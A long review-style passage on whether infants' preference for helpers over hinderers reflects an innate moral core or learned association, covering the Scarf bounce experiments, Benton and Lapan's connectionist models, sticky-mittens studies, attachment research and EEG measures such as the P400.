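The infants' pupils, which widen with arousal, widened more after the harmful act than after the breach of convention, and their faces and behaviour showed more concern. The event on stage was the same in both cases, so the infants must have used what they had heard. They also looked ahead differently when the actor was about to use the wrong tool than when she was using the right one, so they had apparently followed the rule. Their weaker reaction to the breach of convention was therefore not just due to missing it.

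These infants distinguished harm from rule-breaking, which is close to the distinction that Dahl and Killen look for in older children. But they did not show that they thought the harm was forbidden, since a child can feel sorry for someone whose picture has been torn up without blaming the person who tore it. An 18-month-old who can follow a conversation about tools and pictures has also had a long time to learn what upsets people, so the result does little to explain why a 6-month-old would reach for a helper.

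### Partial evaluation as a root of morality

Nativists answer the charge of partiality by pointing out that adults also favour their own group and judge the same act differently depending on who suffers it. Woo and colleagues acknowledge that infants' bias might look like immaturity, but say it matches how adults around the world think and behave. They also accept a self-serving origin, since they believe the moral core probably evolved to help people select cooperative partners. A preference with that origin can still be the basis from which moral judgement develops.

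This is a reasonable defence of the word "core", but it leaves unexplained two of the features that most clearly separate moral judgement from liking. If infants' evaluations are partial, the core cannot explain how people come to think that a stranger with odd tastes deserves the same treatment as a friend, and if infants only rank agents, it cannot explain the idea that an act is forbidden. Bloom has already accepted the first of these consequences, since he credits culture and reason with impartial principles.

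The comparison with adults is also of limited help, because adults are biased but can recognise bias as a fault, in themselves and in their group. Dahl and Killen describe how children increasingly challenge unfair group norms as they get older, and come to see it as wrong to exclude someone because of a stereotype. Infants who side against the bean-eater share the adults' bias, but nobody has shown that they also share the standard by which adults criticise it.

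These concessions bring the nativists close to their critics, since Dahl and Killen themselves call infants' abilities important precursors to morality. The two sides still disagree about whether the precursor is specifically a response to how agents treat each other or a broader liking for agents that are familiar, similar or sociable. If both impartial and partial choices count as signs of a moral core, neither can count as evidence against it. Nativists could make the claim testable again by saying which later judgements depend on the early preference. The link between infants' choices and callous traits at age 4 is a start, but warm, attentive caregiving could also explain it by influencing both.

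## How association learning could produce the preference

Unlike the moral and self-interested readings of infants' choices, the association account does not assume that infants notice one character helping another. An infant might favour the helper because something pleasant kept happening when the helper was around, or because the infant has had pleasant experiences with agents that move the same way.

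### The bounce at the top of the hill

In the original hill scene, the climber bounced up and down after the helper had pushed it to the top, rattling against the stage. It did not bounce after the hinderer had pushed it down. In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, Damian Scarf and his colleagues at the University of Otago proposed that infants like the bounce and dislike the collision when one character bumps into another. If b is the appeal of the bounce and c the unpleasantness of the collision, the characters score as follows:

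- helper: b − c
- neutral character: 0
- hinderer: −c

If the appeal of the bounce (b) is greater than the unpleasantness of the collision (c), infants should prefer the helper to the neutral character and the neutral character to the hinderer, which is the order Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported in 2007. If b and c are equal, infants should avoid the hinderer but have no preference between the helper and the neutral character, as the 3-month-olds did. Scarf and colleagues suggested that the bounce may appeal less to younger babies. That would fit the 3-month-olds' results only because the account lets b change with age.

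If the climber doesn't bounce at the top, the helper's score falls to −c and infants should choose the neutral character. Scarf and colleagues tested this with eight 10-month-olds. The helper pushed the climber to the top, where the climber stayed still. The neutral character followed the same path while the climber waited at the bottom. Seven of the eight infants chose the neutral character.

A second experiment, with 48 infants of the same age, varied when the climber bounced.

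| When the climber bounced | Chose the helper | Chose the hinderer |
|---|---|---|
| At the top, after help | 12 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| At the bottom, after hindrance | 4 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Both times | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

The groups were small, and Scarf and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. With the usual two-tailed tests, none of these preferences would be statistically significant by itself. The reversal between the first two groups is better evidence, because a gap that large would appear in only about 1% of experiments if the timing of the bounce made no difference.

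Infants may also have taken the bounce as a sign of how the climber felt. To an adult, a climber that bounces at the bottom of the hill seems glad to be there, so the character that pushed it down seems to have helped it. Infants who judged the characters by how things turned out for the climber could therefore have made the same choices as infants who only liked watching the bouncing.

In Hamlin's later gaze study, the climber never bounced, so the formula gives both characters a score of −c and predicts no preference. Most infants still chose the helper. Scarf and colleagues thought that similar eye-catching events might explain the results in the ball and box scenes, but they did not test this. In Woo and Spelke's box experiments, infants preferred one rabbit to the other although the bear celebrated for neither.

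### Learning which movements go together

A more ambitious association account does not rely on the bounce. In *Moral masters or moral apprentices*, Benton and Lapan (2021) propose that infants respond to whether a character's action is "concordant" with the protagonist's, like the helper moving uphill with the climber, or "discordant", like the hinderer moving downhill against it. On their account, long experience with real people leads infants to expect agents that act concordantly to be more capable of interaction, so they choose the character that seems better at interacting.

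Benton and Lapan think infants reach this expectation through a "second-order correlation". If A goes with B, and A also goes with C, a learner may come to expect B and C to go together without seeing them together. For example, a baby's father sometimes copies its sounds and at other times plays with it. Because copying and playing both go with the father, the baby could come to expect playfulness from anyone who copies, including a puppet. Experiments have shown that 20-month-olds can make such links, but the account is right only if much younger infants can too.

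Benton and Lapan tested their idea with a connectionist model, a computer program made of simple units joined by links of different strengths, or weights. Each unit passes activity to the units it is linked to, and learning consists of changes in the weights. In the simplest case, a single link runs from a unit for "moves together" to a unit for "interacts". After each event, the weight w changes in proportion to the error in the prediction:

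change in w = learning rate × (what happened − what the network predicted)

Suppose the weight w starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and interaction (scored as 1) follows every time two agents move together. The weight is 0.1 after one such event, 0.65 after ten and 0.88 after twenty. The network predicts interaction from joint movement, although none of its units represents a goal, an intention or help.

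*How infants learn about people and object causal action* (Benton, 2023) describes a later model that shows what such a simulation involves. The model simulates how infants learn that people can set each other in motion from a distance while objects have to touch, so it is not a model of helping. It imitates 7-month-olds whom Spelke and two colleagues tested in 1995.

| Stage | What Benton did | What it stands for |
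|---|---|---|
| Input | Used separate units for two individuals, for whether each had legs, and for the position of whichever was moving | What an infant can see |
| Pretraining | Ran through 48 events 600 times; people moved other people by touch or from a distance, and objects moved other objects only by touch | Everyday life before the experiment |
| Habituation | Presented new people or new objects without showing their motion | Shows in which a screen hid the moment of contact |
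| Test | Measured the network's error for events with and without contact | Looking time |

During training, the network had to reproduce the individuals it was given and predict where the movement would be a moment later. A standard procedure called backpropagation then calculated how much each weight had contributed to the error and adjusted it to reduce that error. "Context" units kept a copy of the network's previous state, so its predictions could depend on what had just happened.

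When the test involved objects, the network's average error was 65.6 for events without contact and 51.4 for events with contact. The gap was smaller for people. Spelke's infants showed a similar pattern. They looked longer when one object made another move without touching it, but equally long at both events when people took part. Nearly all of the network's learning came from pretraining on 28,800 events. If infants learn in the same way, the few shows they watch in the laboratory mainly activate expectations they already have.

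### The four results that the model reproduces

Benton and Lapan ran five simulations of results from four papers by Hamlin and her collaborators, and report that their network can account for the pattern in each. Movement explains some of these results more naturally than it explains others.

| Paper | What infants did | How movement could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) | Chose the helper in the hill scene | The helper moves up with the climber and the hinderer moves against it |
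| Hamlin and Wynn (2011) | Chose the helper in the ball and box scenes | The helper lifts the lid with the protagonist or sends the ball back, and the hinderer slams the lid or leaves with the ball |
| Hamlin (2013) | At 8 months, chose a failed helper over a failed hinderer | The failed helper still pulls at the lid with the protagonist |
| Hamlin, Wynn and two colleagues (2011) | At 8 months, chose a puppet that gave a ball to a helper, and one that took a ball from a hinderer | Movement alone cannot, because giving and taking look the same whoever the target is |

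The 5-month-olds in the 2013 study saw the same movements but had no preference. This fits the association account only if they had not yet learned enough, which is hard to reconcile with their preference for the successful helper in the box scene, where the cue is much the same.

Reproducing a result shows only that a mechanism could have produced it. In his work on causes, Benton writes that a successful simulation would not disconfirm core knowledge but would suggest that innate knowledge may be unnecessary. Showing that learning could produce the preference still matters, because nativists often argue that learning cannot explain such early and consistent preferences. The failed replications are also a problem for the model, because infants who had learned to favour concordant movement should have chosen the helper in those studies as well.

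### What the modeller builds in

How much the networks have to learn depends on how the modeller prepares their input. Benton's 2023 model included units that indicated whether an individual had legs, so the network never had to find legs in an image. He chose training events in which every person had legs and no object did, though he notes that more realistic simulations might mix the two. He also grants that infants have some inborn perceptual biases, such as a tendency to look at faces and movement.

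The association account of helping requires infants to class the helper's and climber's movements as concordant action. The two start in different places and collide, and then one leaves the stage. An infant has to treat this as moving together before it can learn anything about agents that move together. Infants could perhaps learn the category from watching people, but a model that starts with "concordant" and "discordant" as inputs does not explain how.

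Expecting a puppet to be good at interaction is also different from liking it. The account explains the preference only if infants want to interact, or attach a positive value to agents that can. If this value is unlearned, it is a prior of the kind nativists say infants need, although an innate liking for company is a much weaker assumption than an innate moral core. If infants learn the value, the obvious source is the food, comfort and play that come with company, and a full model would have to include them.

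A network could also learn something that works like an understanding of goals. *Do Infants Use a Rationality Principle*, an abstract from the University of Pittsburgh Brain Institute, describes a network meant to explain why 6-month-olds are sensitive to efficient action. The network generalises over many similar events and has no built-in principle of rational action. If such a network learned to predict the shortest available path to an end point whatever the obstacles, it would do much of what the teleological stance does. The dispute would then be about how infants come to understand goals, rather than whether they need that understanding to recognise help.

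### Identical movements with different meanings

Experiments that hold movement constant, such as the one in which the elephants either had or had not seen the lion choose a toy, are the hardest to explain with Benton and Lapan's account. In a direct reply to Benton and Lapan, Woo and colleagues also argue that characters who prevent harm or share fairly do not imitate or move along with anyone.

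In *Friend or Foe* (Buon, Jacob, Margules and colleagues, 2014), 10-month-olds preferred the person who comforted a human and kicked a backpack, and so did 29-month-olds. An association account can explain this if infants learn about combinations, such as a kick and a human, rather than about kicks in general. Most babies have had some chance to see that people who get hurt become upset.

Buon and colleagues also describe an older experiment by Premack and Premack with one-year-olds. Some infants habituated to a ball that caressed or helped another ball, and others to a ball that hit or obstructed another. When the infants then saw a new instance of hitting, only those who had watched the friendly acts regained interest. Obstructing and hitting are different movements, yet infants seem to have put them in one category. They could have learned by that age that both tend to have bad results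 for someone.

Association learning in the broad sense is therefore harder to refute than the idea that infants like agents that move together. A modeller could reproduce the elephant experiment by adding a unit that is active if an elephant was on stage when the lion made its choice. But then the modeller, not the learning process, would have picked out the fact that matters. A convincing network would have to learn from ordinary scenes that an agent's presence at an earlier event changes what its later actions mean.

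### Harming a puppet that has hindered others

If infants merely associate giving with good things and taking with bad things, they should always prefer a giver. In 2011, Hamlin, Wynn and their colleagues found that 8-month-olds preferred a puppet that took a ball from a hinderer, whereas 5-month-olds preferred givers whether the target had helped or hindered. In *Context-dependent social evaluation in 4.5-month-old human infants*, Hamlin (2014) investigated whether the younger infants differed because they could not yet consider a puppet's past or because they had not had time to take in a complicated show with five characters.

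To give infants more time, she habituated 55 babies, aged 4.5 months on average, to the first part of the show. A cow tried to open a box, one pig helped it and another pig slammed the lid. One of the pigs then played with a ball and dropped it. One tiger (the giver) rolled the ball back and another (the taker) ran off with it, and the infants chose between the tigers. 25 of 28 infants reached for the giver when the pig was the helper, and 21 of 27 reached for the taker when the pig was the hinderer. In the 2011 study, only 2 of 16 five-month-olds reached for the taker when the pig was the hinderer.

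This does not yet show that infants were judging the pig's conduct. They might prefer events to keep the same tone, with bad things continuing to happen around a character already associated with them. Scarf and colleagues had raised this objection, known as "valence matching", against the 2011 study. Hamlin's second experiment tested it by making the pig a victim. Two pigs tried to open the box, and the cow helped one but slammed the lid shut when the other tried. The pig that the cow had hindered then dropped the ball.

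| Target of the giving and taking | If infants just like givers | If infants match good with good and bad with bad | If infants judge the target's conduct | Infants who chose the giver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful pig | Giver | Giver | Giver | 25 of 28 |
| Hindering pig | Giver | Taker | Taker | 6 of 27 |
| Victim pig | Giver | Taker | Giver | 18 of 27 |

Only the third explanation predicts the right favourite in every row. But 18 of 27 is not significantly different from chance, so the case against matching depends mainly on the difference between the victim and hinderer conditions, which was significant. Infants were also less keen on the giver when the pig was a victim than when it was helpful. Hamlin accepts that matching may play some part at this age, and suggests that infants may think a little less of a victim, as adults sometimes do.

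The study has other limitations. To meet a journal's deadline, Hamlin stopped collecting data before reaching her planned 32 infants per group. In the victim experiment she kept 27 infants and excluded 25, eight of them because of mistakes in the procedure. These mistakes happened largely because assistants slipped into the more familiar puppet routines.

Taken at face value, the results rule out any account in which infants just add up their associations with the pig and with the tiger's act, since they would then always prefer the giver. A network can produce the reversal if it has "hidden" units between input and output that respond to combinations of inputs. It could learn that taking is bad when the target is good, but good when the target is bad. However, it would need training events with that pattern, and it is hard to think of many that a 4-month-old would have seen. Infants with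 siblings, who have presumably seen more squabbles, chose no differently from those without, although there were too few of them to rule out a modest difference.

Benton and Lapan tried to reproduce the results of the 2011 study but not the 2014 one. Running their network on the victim condition with less pretraining, to match the younger infants, would be a simple test of the model on a result it did not have to fit.

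### Predictions and later models

One of the two predictions that most clearly separate the model from the moral core concerns scenes in which the character that moves with the protagonist is not the one that helps it. Suppose one character climbs alongside the protagonist but gets in its way, while another pulls the protagonist up on a rope by moving in the opposite direction. Infants should choose the first character if they follow movement and the second if they evaluate help. Benton and Lapan point out that the model fits Powell and Spelke's finding that infants like imitators that help nobody, but that finding does not test one cue against the other. Woo and Spelke's box experiments come closer to such a test, because in one of them 8-month-olds favoured help over imitation.

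The other prediction is that the preference depends on infants' experience. A network with no pretraining should have no preference, and one trained on a world where the agents that interact are the ones that oppose each other should favour the hinderer. Nativists would expect a preference for the helper in both cases. Age is a rough measure of experience, and Woo and Spelke cite a meta-analysis which found that older infants do not prefer helpers more strongly than younger ones. This is evidence against gradual learning, but it is not decisive, because learning can level off early, as the weight in the simple example does after about twenty events.

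The closest work to a direct test concerns causes rather than helping. Vanderbilt University's *Benton leads study on infants understanding of causal action* (2023) describes a plan to repeat the network experiments with infants, measuring their looking as they watch videos of cartoon people and objects. Benton's simulations included objects with human parts and people with object parts, and he presents the network's response to these mixtures as a prediction for future research. If legs alone lead infants to expect action at a distance, infants should be less surprised when an object with legs acts on another without touching it than when an object without legs does, whereas a core system for agents would give legs no special role.

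Networks that learn from scenes instead of hand-picked features would be a fairer test of how much can be learned from experience. In 2023, three such networks failed to capture the expectations that 11-month-olds have about agents' goals and efficient actions. The scenes did not involve helping, and their failure is weak evidence about what later networks could learn.

Statistical learning can produce a stated preference for helpers in a language model. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) reports that Google's LaMDA always favoured the helper in a verbal version of the task. LaMDA got a perfect score only on this experiment and did far worse on causal reasoning. But LaMDA, unlike a baby, learned from text in which people constantly praise help and condemn harm, and which may well have included descriptions of Hamlin's experiments.

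The most informative experiment with infants would change their experience. Researchers could show one group many scenes in which agents that move together go on to play, show another group scenes in which agents that move against each other go on to play, and then give both groups the usual choice between a helper and a hinderer. If a few sessions changed which character infants preferred, the association account would have the direct support it now lacks. Nobody appears to have run such a study.

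## What infants learn from acting, being helped and being cared for

Researchers have changed infants' experience to see how it affects their understanding of reaching, and an infant needs some understanding of this kind to recognise help. Learning theorists also appeal to everyday experience that is harder to control. Other people help babies get what they want, and caregivers comfort and look after them. Any of these experiences could create a liking for helpers, or just make an existing one stronger, weaker or easier to apply.

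### Picking up toys with sticky mittens

Babies usually start reaching for objects accurately between 4 and 6 months. At about the same age, they begin to pass Woodward's test, looking longer when an actor grasps a new toy than when she reaches to a new place for the old one. Infants may therefore come to understand other people's reaches by reaching for things themselves. Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005), in *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants' perception of others' actions*, tested this by letting 30 babies pick things up earlier than they normally could.

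Each baby sat at a table with a small teddy bear and a ball. After three minutes with bare hands, the baby wore mittens with Velcro on the palms for 200 seconds. The toys had matching Velcro, so the baby could pick one up with a clumsy swipe. Half the babies did this before Woodward's test and half afterwards. The actor in the test wore a similar mitten and reached for larger versions of the same toys.

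Of the 15 babies who had already used the mittens, 11 looked longer when the actor grasped the new toy, compared with 4 of the 15 who had not yet used them. Among the babies with practice, the effect was stronger in those who had spent more time looking at a toy while touching it with a mitten (correlation 0.57). Time spent looking at the toys did not by itself predict the effect, so familiarity with them is unlikely to explain it, although 15 babies are too few to compare correlations with much confidence.

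In *Learning from their own actions*, Gerson and Woodward compared 30 babies who acted for themselves with 30 who only watched, and found that acting had an effect that watching did not. Van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020) reviewed 17 later studies in *The sticky mittens paradigm* and judged that training with sticky mittens clearly changes how babies perceive other people's actions. They found much weaker evidence that it improves babies' own reaching. In one study, babies who wore mittens that did not stick reached more afterwards than babies who wore sticky ones. If the training does not teach babies to reach, a new motor skill is unlikely to be the reason they understand others better.

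Babies may learn something narrower from the mittens. Sommerville and colleagues suggested that babies might discover that a mitten makes a toy move, and so pay attention to which toy the actor's mitten touches. This would fit another result from Gerson and Woodward, who found no effect when the actor reached for toys the babies had not practised with.

### Gaining a concept or putting one to use

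In 2013, Skerry and colleagues used sticky mittens to study whether babies expect people to act efficiently. According to van den Berg and Gredebäck, 3-month-olds repeatedly saw a person reach over an obstacle for an object. The obstacle then disappeared, and the person either reached straight for the object or made the same detour. Babies who had practised with sticky mittens responded differently to the two reaches, but those who had worn ordinary mittens or none did not.

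A few minutes of swiping at toys gives a baby little chance to learn that people take the shortest path. Skerry and colleagues therefore think that babies already expect efficient action, as the teleological stance implies, but cannot apply this expectation to a reach until they recognise what the reach is for. If so, the mittens help babies identify the goal of one kind of action without teaching them what a goal is.

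If so, babies without practice should succeed when something else makes the goal clear. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, tested 152 untrained 3-month-olds. The babies had no strong preference between efficient and inefficient reaches when a person grasped an object and moved it, but they did distinguish the two when the person's touch changed the object's state. Practice with mittens is not necessary, but it may still help. When the researchers combined their five experiments with the five by Skerry and colleagues, the effect was larger in babies who had practised.

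Liu, Brooks and Spelke also argue that if mitten training gave babies a new concept of a goal, they should apply it more widely than they do. This counts against the idea that babies suddenly learn a general concept, but it doesn't rule out learning. A baby could first learn about one mitten and two toys, and then generalise over months of practice, which a 200-second session can't reproduce.

Woo, Liu and Spelke also object that a baby must understand its own goals before it can learn from its own actions that other people have goals, and it is not obvious how it could come to understand them from sensations of light, sound and movement alone. They add that infants understand actions they have never performed, such as jumping over a barrier or climbing a hill. If 3-month-olds really prefer the helper in the hill and ball scenes, they do so before they can climb or fetch a ball, so the preference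 cannot require practice of those actions.

Babies who fail Woodward's test may still have a concept of goals. The actor first reaches repeatedly for the same toy in the same place, so a baby who thinks the goal could be either the toy or the place has no reason to look longer when the toy changes than when the place changes.

The concept could still be learned. By 3 months, babies have watched people reach many times, and they have been moving their own hands since before birth. Van den Berg and Gredebäck report that fetuses at 22 weeks already move their hands differently depending on where the hand is going. Babies might learn about efficiency by noticing when a hand strays from the straight path, and the reviewers consider this explanation hard to distinguish from an innate one with the available data. Liu (2021) also concludes that the mitten studies show that infants learn about action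 through motor experience, but not what they learn.

### Getting help from other people

A baby can understand what the climber is trying to do without liking whoever helps the climber. The liking could come from help the baby has received, as when a parent moves a rattle closer and the baby enjoys shaking it.

This is plausible, but as Woo and colleagues acknowledged in 2022, researchers still needed to measure such experiences. Without measurements, nativists who think that 3-month-olds have had too little experience and learning theorists who think that 6-month-olds have had plenty are both relying on guesses about infants' daily lives.

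Researchers often use age as a substitute for experience, which can mislead them. Hamlin and Tan (2020), in *The Emergence of Moral Responses and Sensitivity*, describe a 2013 study in which 15-month-olds expected people to divide things equally but 12-month-olds did not. A 2017 study made the fair and unfair outcomes easier to compare by showing them side by side, and 12-month-olds showed the expectation but 6- and 9-month-olds did not. Hamlin and Tan suggested that infants might learn to expect fairness as they see more equal sharing in daily life. Two years later, Woo and colleagues, including Hamlin and Tan, attributed the failures to younger infants' trouble keeping track of larger numbers. If they are right, the expectation looked learned only because the first tests were too hard for younger infants.

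Comparing infants of the same age avoids that problem, but the results are still hard to interpret. Hamlin and Tan report a study by Schmidt and Sommerville in which 15-month-olds who gave away the toy they liked better looked longer at an unfair division, while those who gave away the other toy looked longer at a fair one. Sharing may teach infants to expect fairness, or infants who already expect fairness may share more generously. Parents who share a lot at home could also influence both the sharing and the expectation.

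Researchers could test whether being helped affects infants' choices by randomly assigning some babies to get more help. For two weeks, parents of 5-month-olds would play a daily game with a toy just out of the baby's reach. In one group, the parent would move the toy closer whenever the baby tried to get it. In the other, the parent would move it closer just as often, but at times unrelated to the baby's attempts. Both groups would have the same toys and company, but only the first would be helped. Some babies from each group would then see the ball scene with unfamiliar puppets, shown by an experimenter who did not know which group they were in. The others would see the inanimate control, with a claw as the recipient.

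Such a study would have to be large. If the game raised the proportion of babies choosing the helper from half to two-thirds, researchers would need about 135 babies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

If only the babies who had been getting help chose the helper, that would be good evidence that they had generalised from their own experience. The result would be harder to interpret if both groups preferred the helper but the babies who had been getting help did so more strongly. Every baby has received some help by 5 months, so the game might be strengthening a preference that came from earlier help or one that had developed without it. If the game made no difference, learning theorists could reply that the babies had already learned all they needed to.

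### Secure and insecure attachment

Babies also differ in the care they receive. Securely attached infants readily go to their caregiver for comfort, while insecurely attached infants tend to avoid or resist the caregiver. According to attachment theory, infants form expectations about relationships from this early care. In 2007 Johnson, Dweck and Chen tested whether such expectations affect how infants see other individuals, using an animation much like the hill scene. *Variability in social reasoning* (Dunfield and Johnson, 2015) describes that study and the ones that followed.

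In one experiment, infants of about a year old saw a large "Mommy" ball climb a steep hill and leave a small "Baby" ball crying at the bottom. Securely attached infants expected the Mommy to come back, while insecurely attached infants expected it to ignore the Baby. In a later experiment, the Baby approached either a responsive Mommy or an unresponsive one. Securely attached infants expected the Baby to prefer the responsive Mommy, and insecurely attached infants expected the opposite.

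In another experiment, the Mommy came only part of the way back, and the insecurely attached infants no longer all reacted the same way. Those who resisted their own caregivers were surprised if the Baby moved further away, as securely attached infants were, while those who avoided their caregivers were surprised if the Baby approached. All these groups were small; the 2007 study had 21 infants, 10 of them securely attached.

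Across all the infants, the results did not differ from chance because the secure and insecure groups cancelled each other out. Dunfield and Johnson contrast this with early studies of helpers and hinderers, in which 70% to 100% of infants responded alike. They suggest that everyone understands a practical goal, such as getting up a hill, in much the same way, but that people interpret a baby's wish to reach its mother based on their own relationships. They tested this idea on university students, not infants. Secure and insecure students responded similarly to animations that showed one kind of goal at a time, but differently when an animation combined the two.

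The contrast is less clear now that infants in ManyBabies 4 have split almost evenly between the helper and the hinderer. An even split could mean that infants have no preference, but it could also come from two groups with opposite preferences, as in the attachment studies. The second explanation is speculative, but researchers could test it by measuring infants' attachment and then showing them the hill scene.

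The attachment studies are better evidence that care modifies infants' social understanding than that care creates it. Secure and insecure infants both seem to have recognised that the Mommy had left the Baby, but they differed in what they expected to happen next. The infants were also mostly predicting what others would do, and an infant can expect a mother to stay away without liking her for it.

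Differences among infants may not come entirely from the care they receive. Dunfield and Johnson note that the quality of parenting explains only a minority of the variation in attachment. Differences in a gene for the receptor of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, may affect how infants experience care. Genes could also help explain why studies find a link between parents' concern for justice and infants' brain responses, since parents pass on genes as well as habits.

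### Morality built from relationships

Govrin (2014), in *The ABC of moral development*, gives care a larger role, proposing that infants learn the rules of moral judgement during their first year through exchanges with a caregiver. Long before it can talk, a baby learns what usually happens next, such as whether someone comes when it cries. Govrin thinks adults' moral judgements keep the structure of this relationship. An observer pictures two parties, usually one who acts and one who suffers, and judges what happens between them.

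Govrin objects that Hamlin and others have studied infants as though their minds developed in isolation from their mothers. He compares morality with language. Children are born able to learn to speak, but they learn only if people speak to them. He thinks they likewise become moral only if someone responds to their needs and protects them.

The comparison with language also reveals a weakness in Govrin's theory. Children who hear different languages grow up speaking different languages, which shows how much they learn from what they hear. But Govrin describes the two-party structure of moral judgement as universal and innate, so there is no similar variation to show what infants learn from care. Most harm also involves someone who causes it and someone who suffers it, so people could arrive at this structure without drawing on their first relationship. Govrin acknowledges that there is no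 direct evidence of how infants learn moral principles.

Constructivists such as Dahl and Celia Brownell look for the origins of helping and morality in children's everyday interactions with other people. Woo and colleagues summarise some of the evidence. When toddlers hurt someone or break another moral rule, caregivers talk to them about it and encourage them to think about the consequences for others. Studies have linked these practices to differences in children's later moral development.

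Toddlers' own behaviour gives this account some support. In a 2013 experiment by Dahl, Schuck and Campos, described by Hamlin and Tan, toddlers watched one adult help an experimenter and another hinder her, and then had a chance to help either adult. Children of 26 months helped the helper more than the hinderer, but those of 17 and 22 months did not. But in an earlier study by Hamlin and colleagues, toddlers of 19 to 23 months who had to give a treat to one of two puppets usually gave it to the helper. Younger toddlers may prefer helpers but show it only when they have to choose.

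Constructivists can accept that infants prefer helpers at 6 months, since their main aim is to explain how children come to think that hindering is wrong. Children may well get that idea from conversations about bad behaviour, but these conversations come too late to create the early preference. Constructivists who think that the preference is also learned would have to trace it to infants' exchanges with other people in the first few months.

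### Infants in different cultures

If infants learn to like helpers from the way people treat them, their preferences might differ between communities that raise babies differently. Woo and colleagues cite research showing that adults across cultures largely agree that helping and fairness are right, although they differ in how much weight they give to intentions. This agreement is weak evidence about whether infants learn to like helpers, because babies everywhere depend on others to feed and carry them and could all learn the same preference.

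The Norwegian and Javanese infants tested by Rimol and colleagues chose the helper at almost identical rates, but the groups were so small that the true rates could easily differ by 25 percentage points in either direction. Neither group had a reliable preference, so the study is not evidence of a universal one. ManyBabies 4 is not evidence of a universal preference either, although it included laboratories on five continents.

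Hamlin and Tan call for research to take a multicultural perspective. Comparing cultures would reveal more if researchers chose communities that differ in a specific experience, such as how quickly adults respond when a baby reaches for something, and measured that experience in each family. The learning account would gain support if infants' choices varied with how their own families behaved, including within each community. Similar choices across communities would count against it only if the infants' experiences had differed substantially.

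## Brain-wave and eye-tracking responses to helping and hindering

Researchers cannot use reaching to separate what infants understand from what they like, so some also record infants' brain activity, eye movements or pupil size. These measures can show that an infant distinguishes the helper from the hinderer even if it prefers neither.

### What electrodes on the scalp pick up

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltage changes on the scalp, using a soft net of electrodes that the infant wears. Large numbers of brain cells that are active together produce these voltages. EEG can time the changes to a few thousandths of a second, but it shows only roughly where in the brain they start.

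The brain's response to one showing of a picture is too small to pick out from its other activity. Researchers therefore show the picture many times, line up the recordings from the moment it appears and average them. Unrelated activity tends to cancel out, shrinking to less than a quarter of its original size with 20 recordings. Researchers call what remains an event-related potential.

One part of this averaged response is the P400, a positive voltage over the back and sides of the head. In studies of helping, researchers measure it from 250 to 400 milliseconds after a picture appears. Earlier studies found a larger P400 when infants saw someone point or look towards an object than away from it, so many researchers take it as a sign of social perception. Another part, the Nc, is a negative voltage over the front and centre of the head. They measure it from 400 to 600 milliseconds and take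 it as a sign of attention. If the P400 differs between helper and hinderer but the Nc does not, they infer that infants see a social difference rather than just finding one character more interesting.

Frontal asymmetry is a measure of slow, rhythmic brain waves, which in infants' studies have a frequency of 5 to 8 cycles per second. Researchers compare the power of these waves at one electrode on each side of the forehead:

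asymmetry = ln(power on the right) − ln(power on the left)

Stronger waves mean less activity in the brain underneath, so a higher score means that the left side is relatively more active. Researchers interpret a high score as a tendency to approach and a low one as a tendency to withdraw. In studies from the 1980s, infants showed stronger waves on the right when they reached for their mothers and on the left when they turned away from strangers.

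### Pictures of the helper and the hinderer

In *The neuropsychology of infants' pro-social preferences*, Gredebäck, Kaduk and colleagues (2015) tested 14 six-month-old infants. The infants watched three helping and three hindering animations of the hill scene, then saw still pictures of the helper and the hinderer, one at a time. The pictures showed no helping or hindering, so any difference in the infants' responses had to come from their memory of the animations.

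The P400 averaged 2.36 microvolts for the helper and −0.96 for the hinderer. If infants responded to both characters alike, a gap this large would appear in about 4% of such experiments. The Nc did not differ reliably between the two.

Another 14 infants saw an inanimate control, in which the characters pushed an eyeless ball up or down the hill. The P400 averaged −2.98 microvolts for the upward pusher and −1.0 for the downward pusher, not a reliable difference. The published figures imply that the two experiments differ significantly, so infants were probably not responding only to the direction of the push.

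However, the control removed the protagonist's bouncing as well as its goal. In the helping films, the climber bounced three times at the top while the helper was leaving, but the ball in the control never bounced. Scarf and colleagues had proposed that infants like the helper because they associate it with this bouncing, and the P400 could reflect the same association.

Tan and Hamlin (2022) ran a larger, preregistered study, *Infants' neural responses to helping and hindering scenarios*, with 42 six-month-olds and 32 twelve-month-olds. Their climber did not bounce. The P400 again differed between the characters and the Nc did not, but this time the P400 was larger for the hinderer (5.40 microvolts) than for the helper (3.27 microvolts).

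Gredebäck and colleagues, who found a larger P400 for the helper, suggested that 6-month-olds process positive acts more readily than negative ones. Tan and Hamlin, who found a larger P400 for the hinderer, pointed out that negative faces also produce a larger P400, and that infants may see more agency in someone who causes a bad outcome. Either explanation could be right, but if the P400 can be larger for either character, we can't tell from its size which one an infant likes.

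The best support for Tan and Hamlin's result came in 2025 from their own laboratory. In *Examining the Robustness of Neural Correlates of Infants' Sociomoral Evaluations*, Soleimani, Tan and colleagues repeated the study with films of the box scene. As they had predicted, the P400 was larger for the hinderer in a sample of 36 six-month-olds and 37 twelve-month-olds. The Nc again showed no difference. The P400 result makes it less likely that the response depends on some detail of the hill films, but neither study had an inanimate control.

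An independent team, Licht, Addabbo and colleagues (2023), had obtained different results with the box scene. In *Neural signatures to prosocial and antisocial interactions in young infants*, they found that the Nc was larger for hindering, while a later response that they link with evaluation was larger for helping. According to Soleimani and colleagues, the study found no difference in the P400 but found one in the N290, an earlier response associated with faces. They object that the infants had seen only two helping and two hindering films. The recordings were also timed from the first of four pictures, which showed the protagonist trying to open the box before anyone had helped or hindered.

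### Approach and avoidance

Jason Cowell and Jean Decety (2015) recorded brain activity in children aged 12 to 24 months as they watched the hill scene. According to Tan and Hamlin, frontal asymmetry in this sample of 25 pointed towards withdrawal during hindering and approach during helping. *Social information affects adults' evaluation of fairness in distributions* reports that the averaged voltage near the top of the head was larger for prosocial scenes between 300 and 500 milliseconds.

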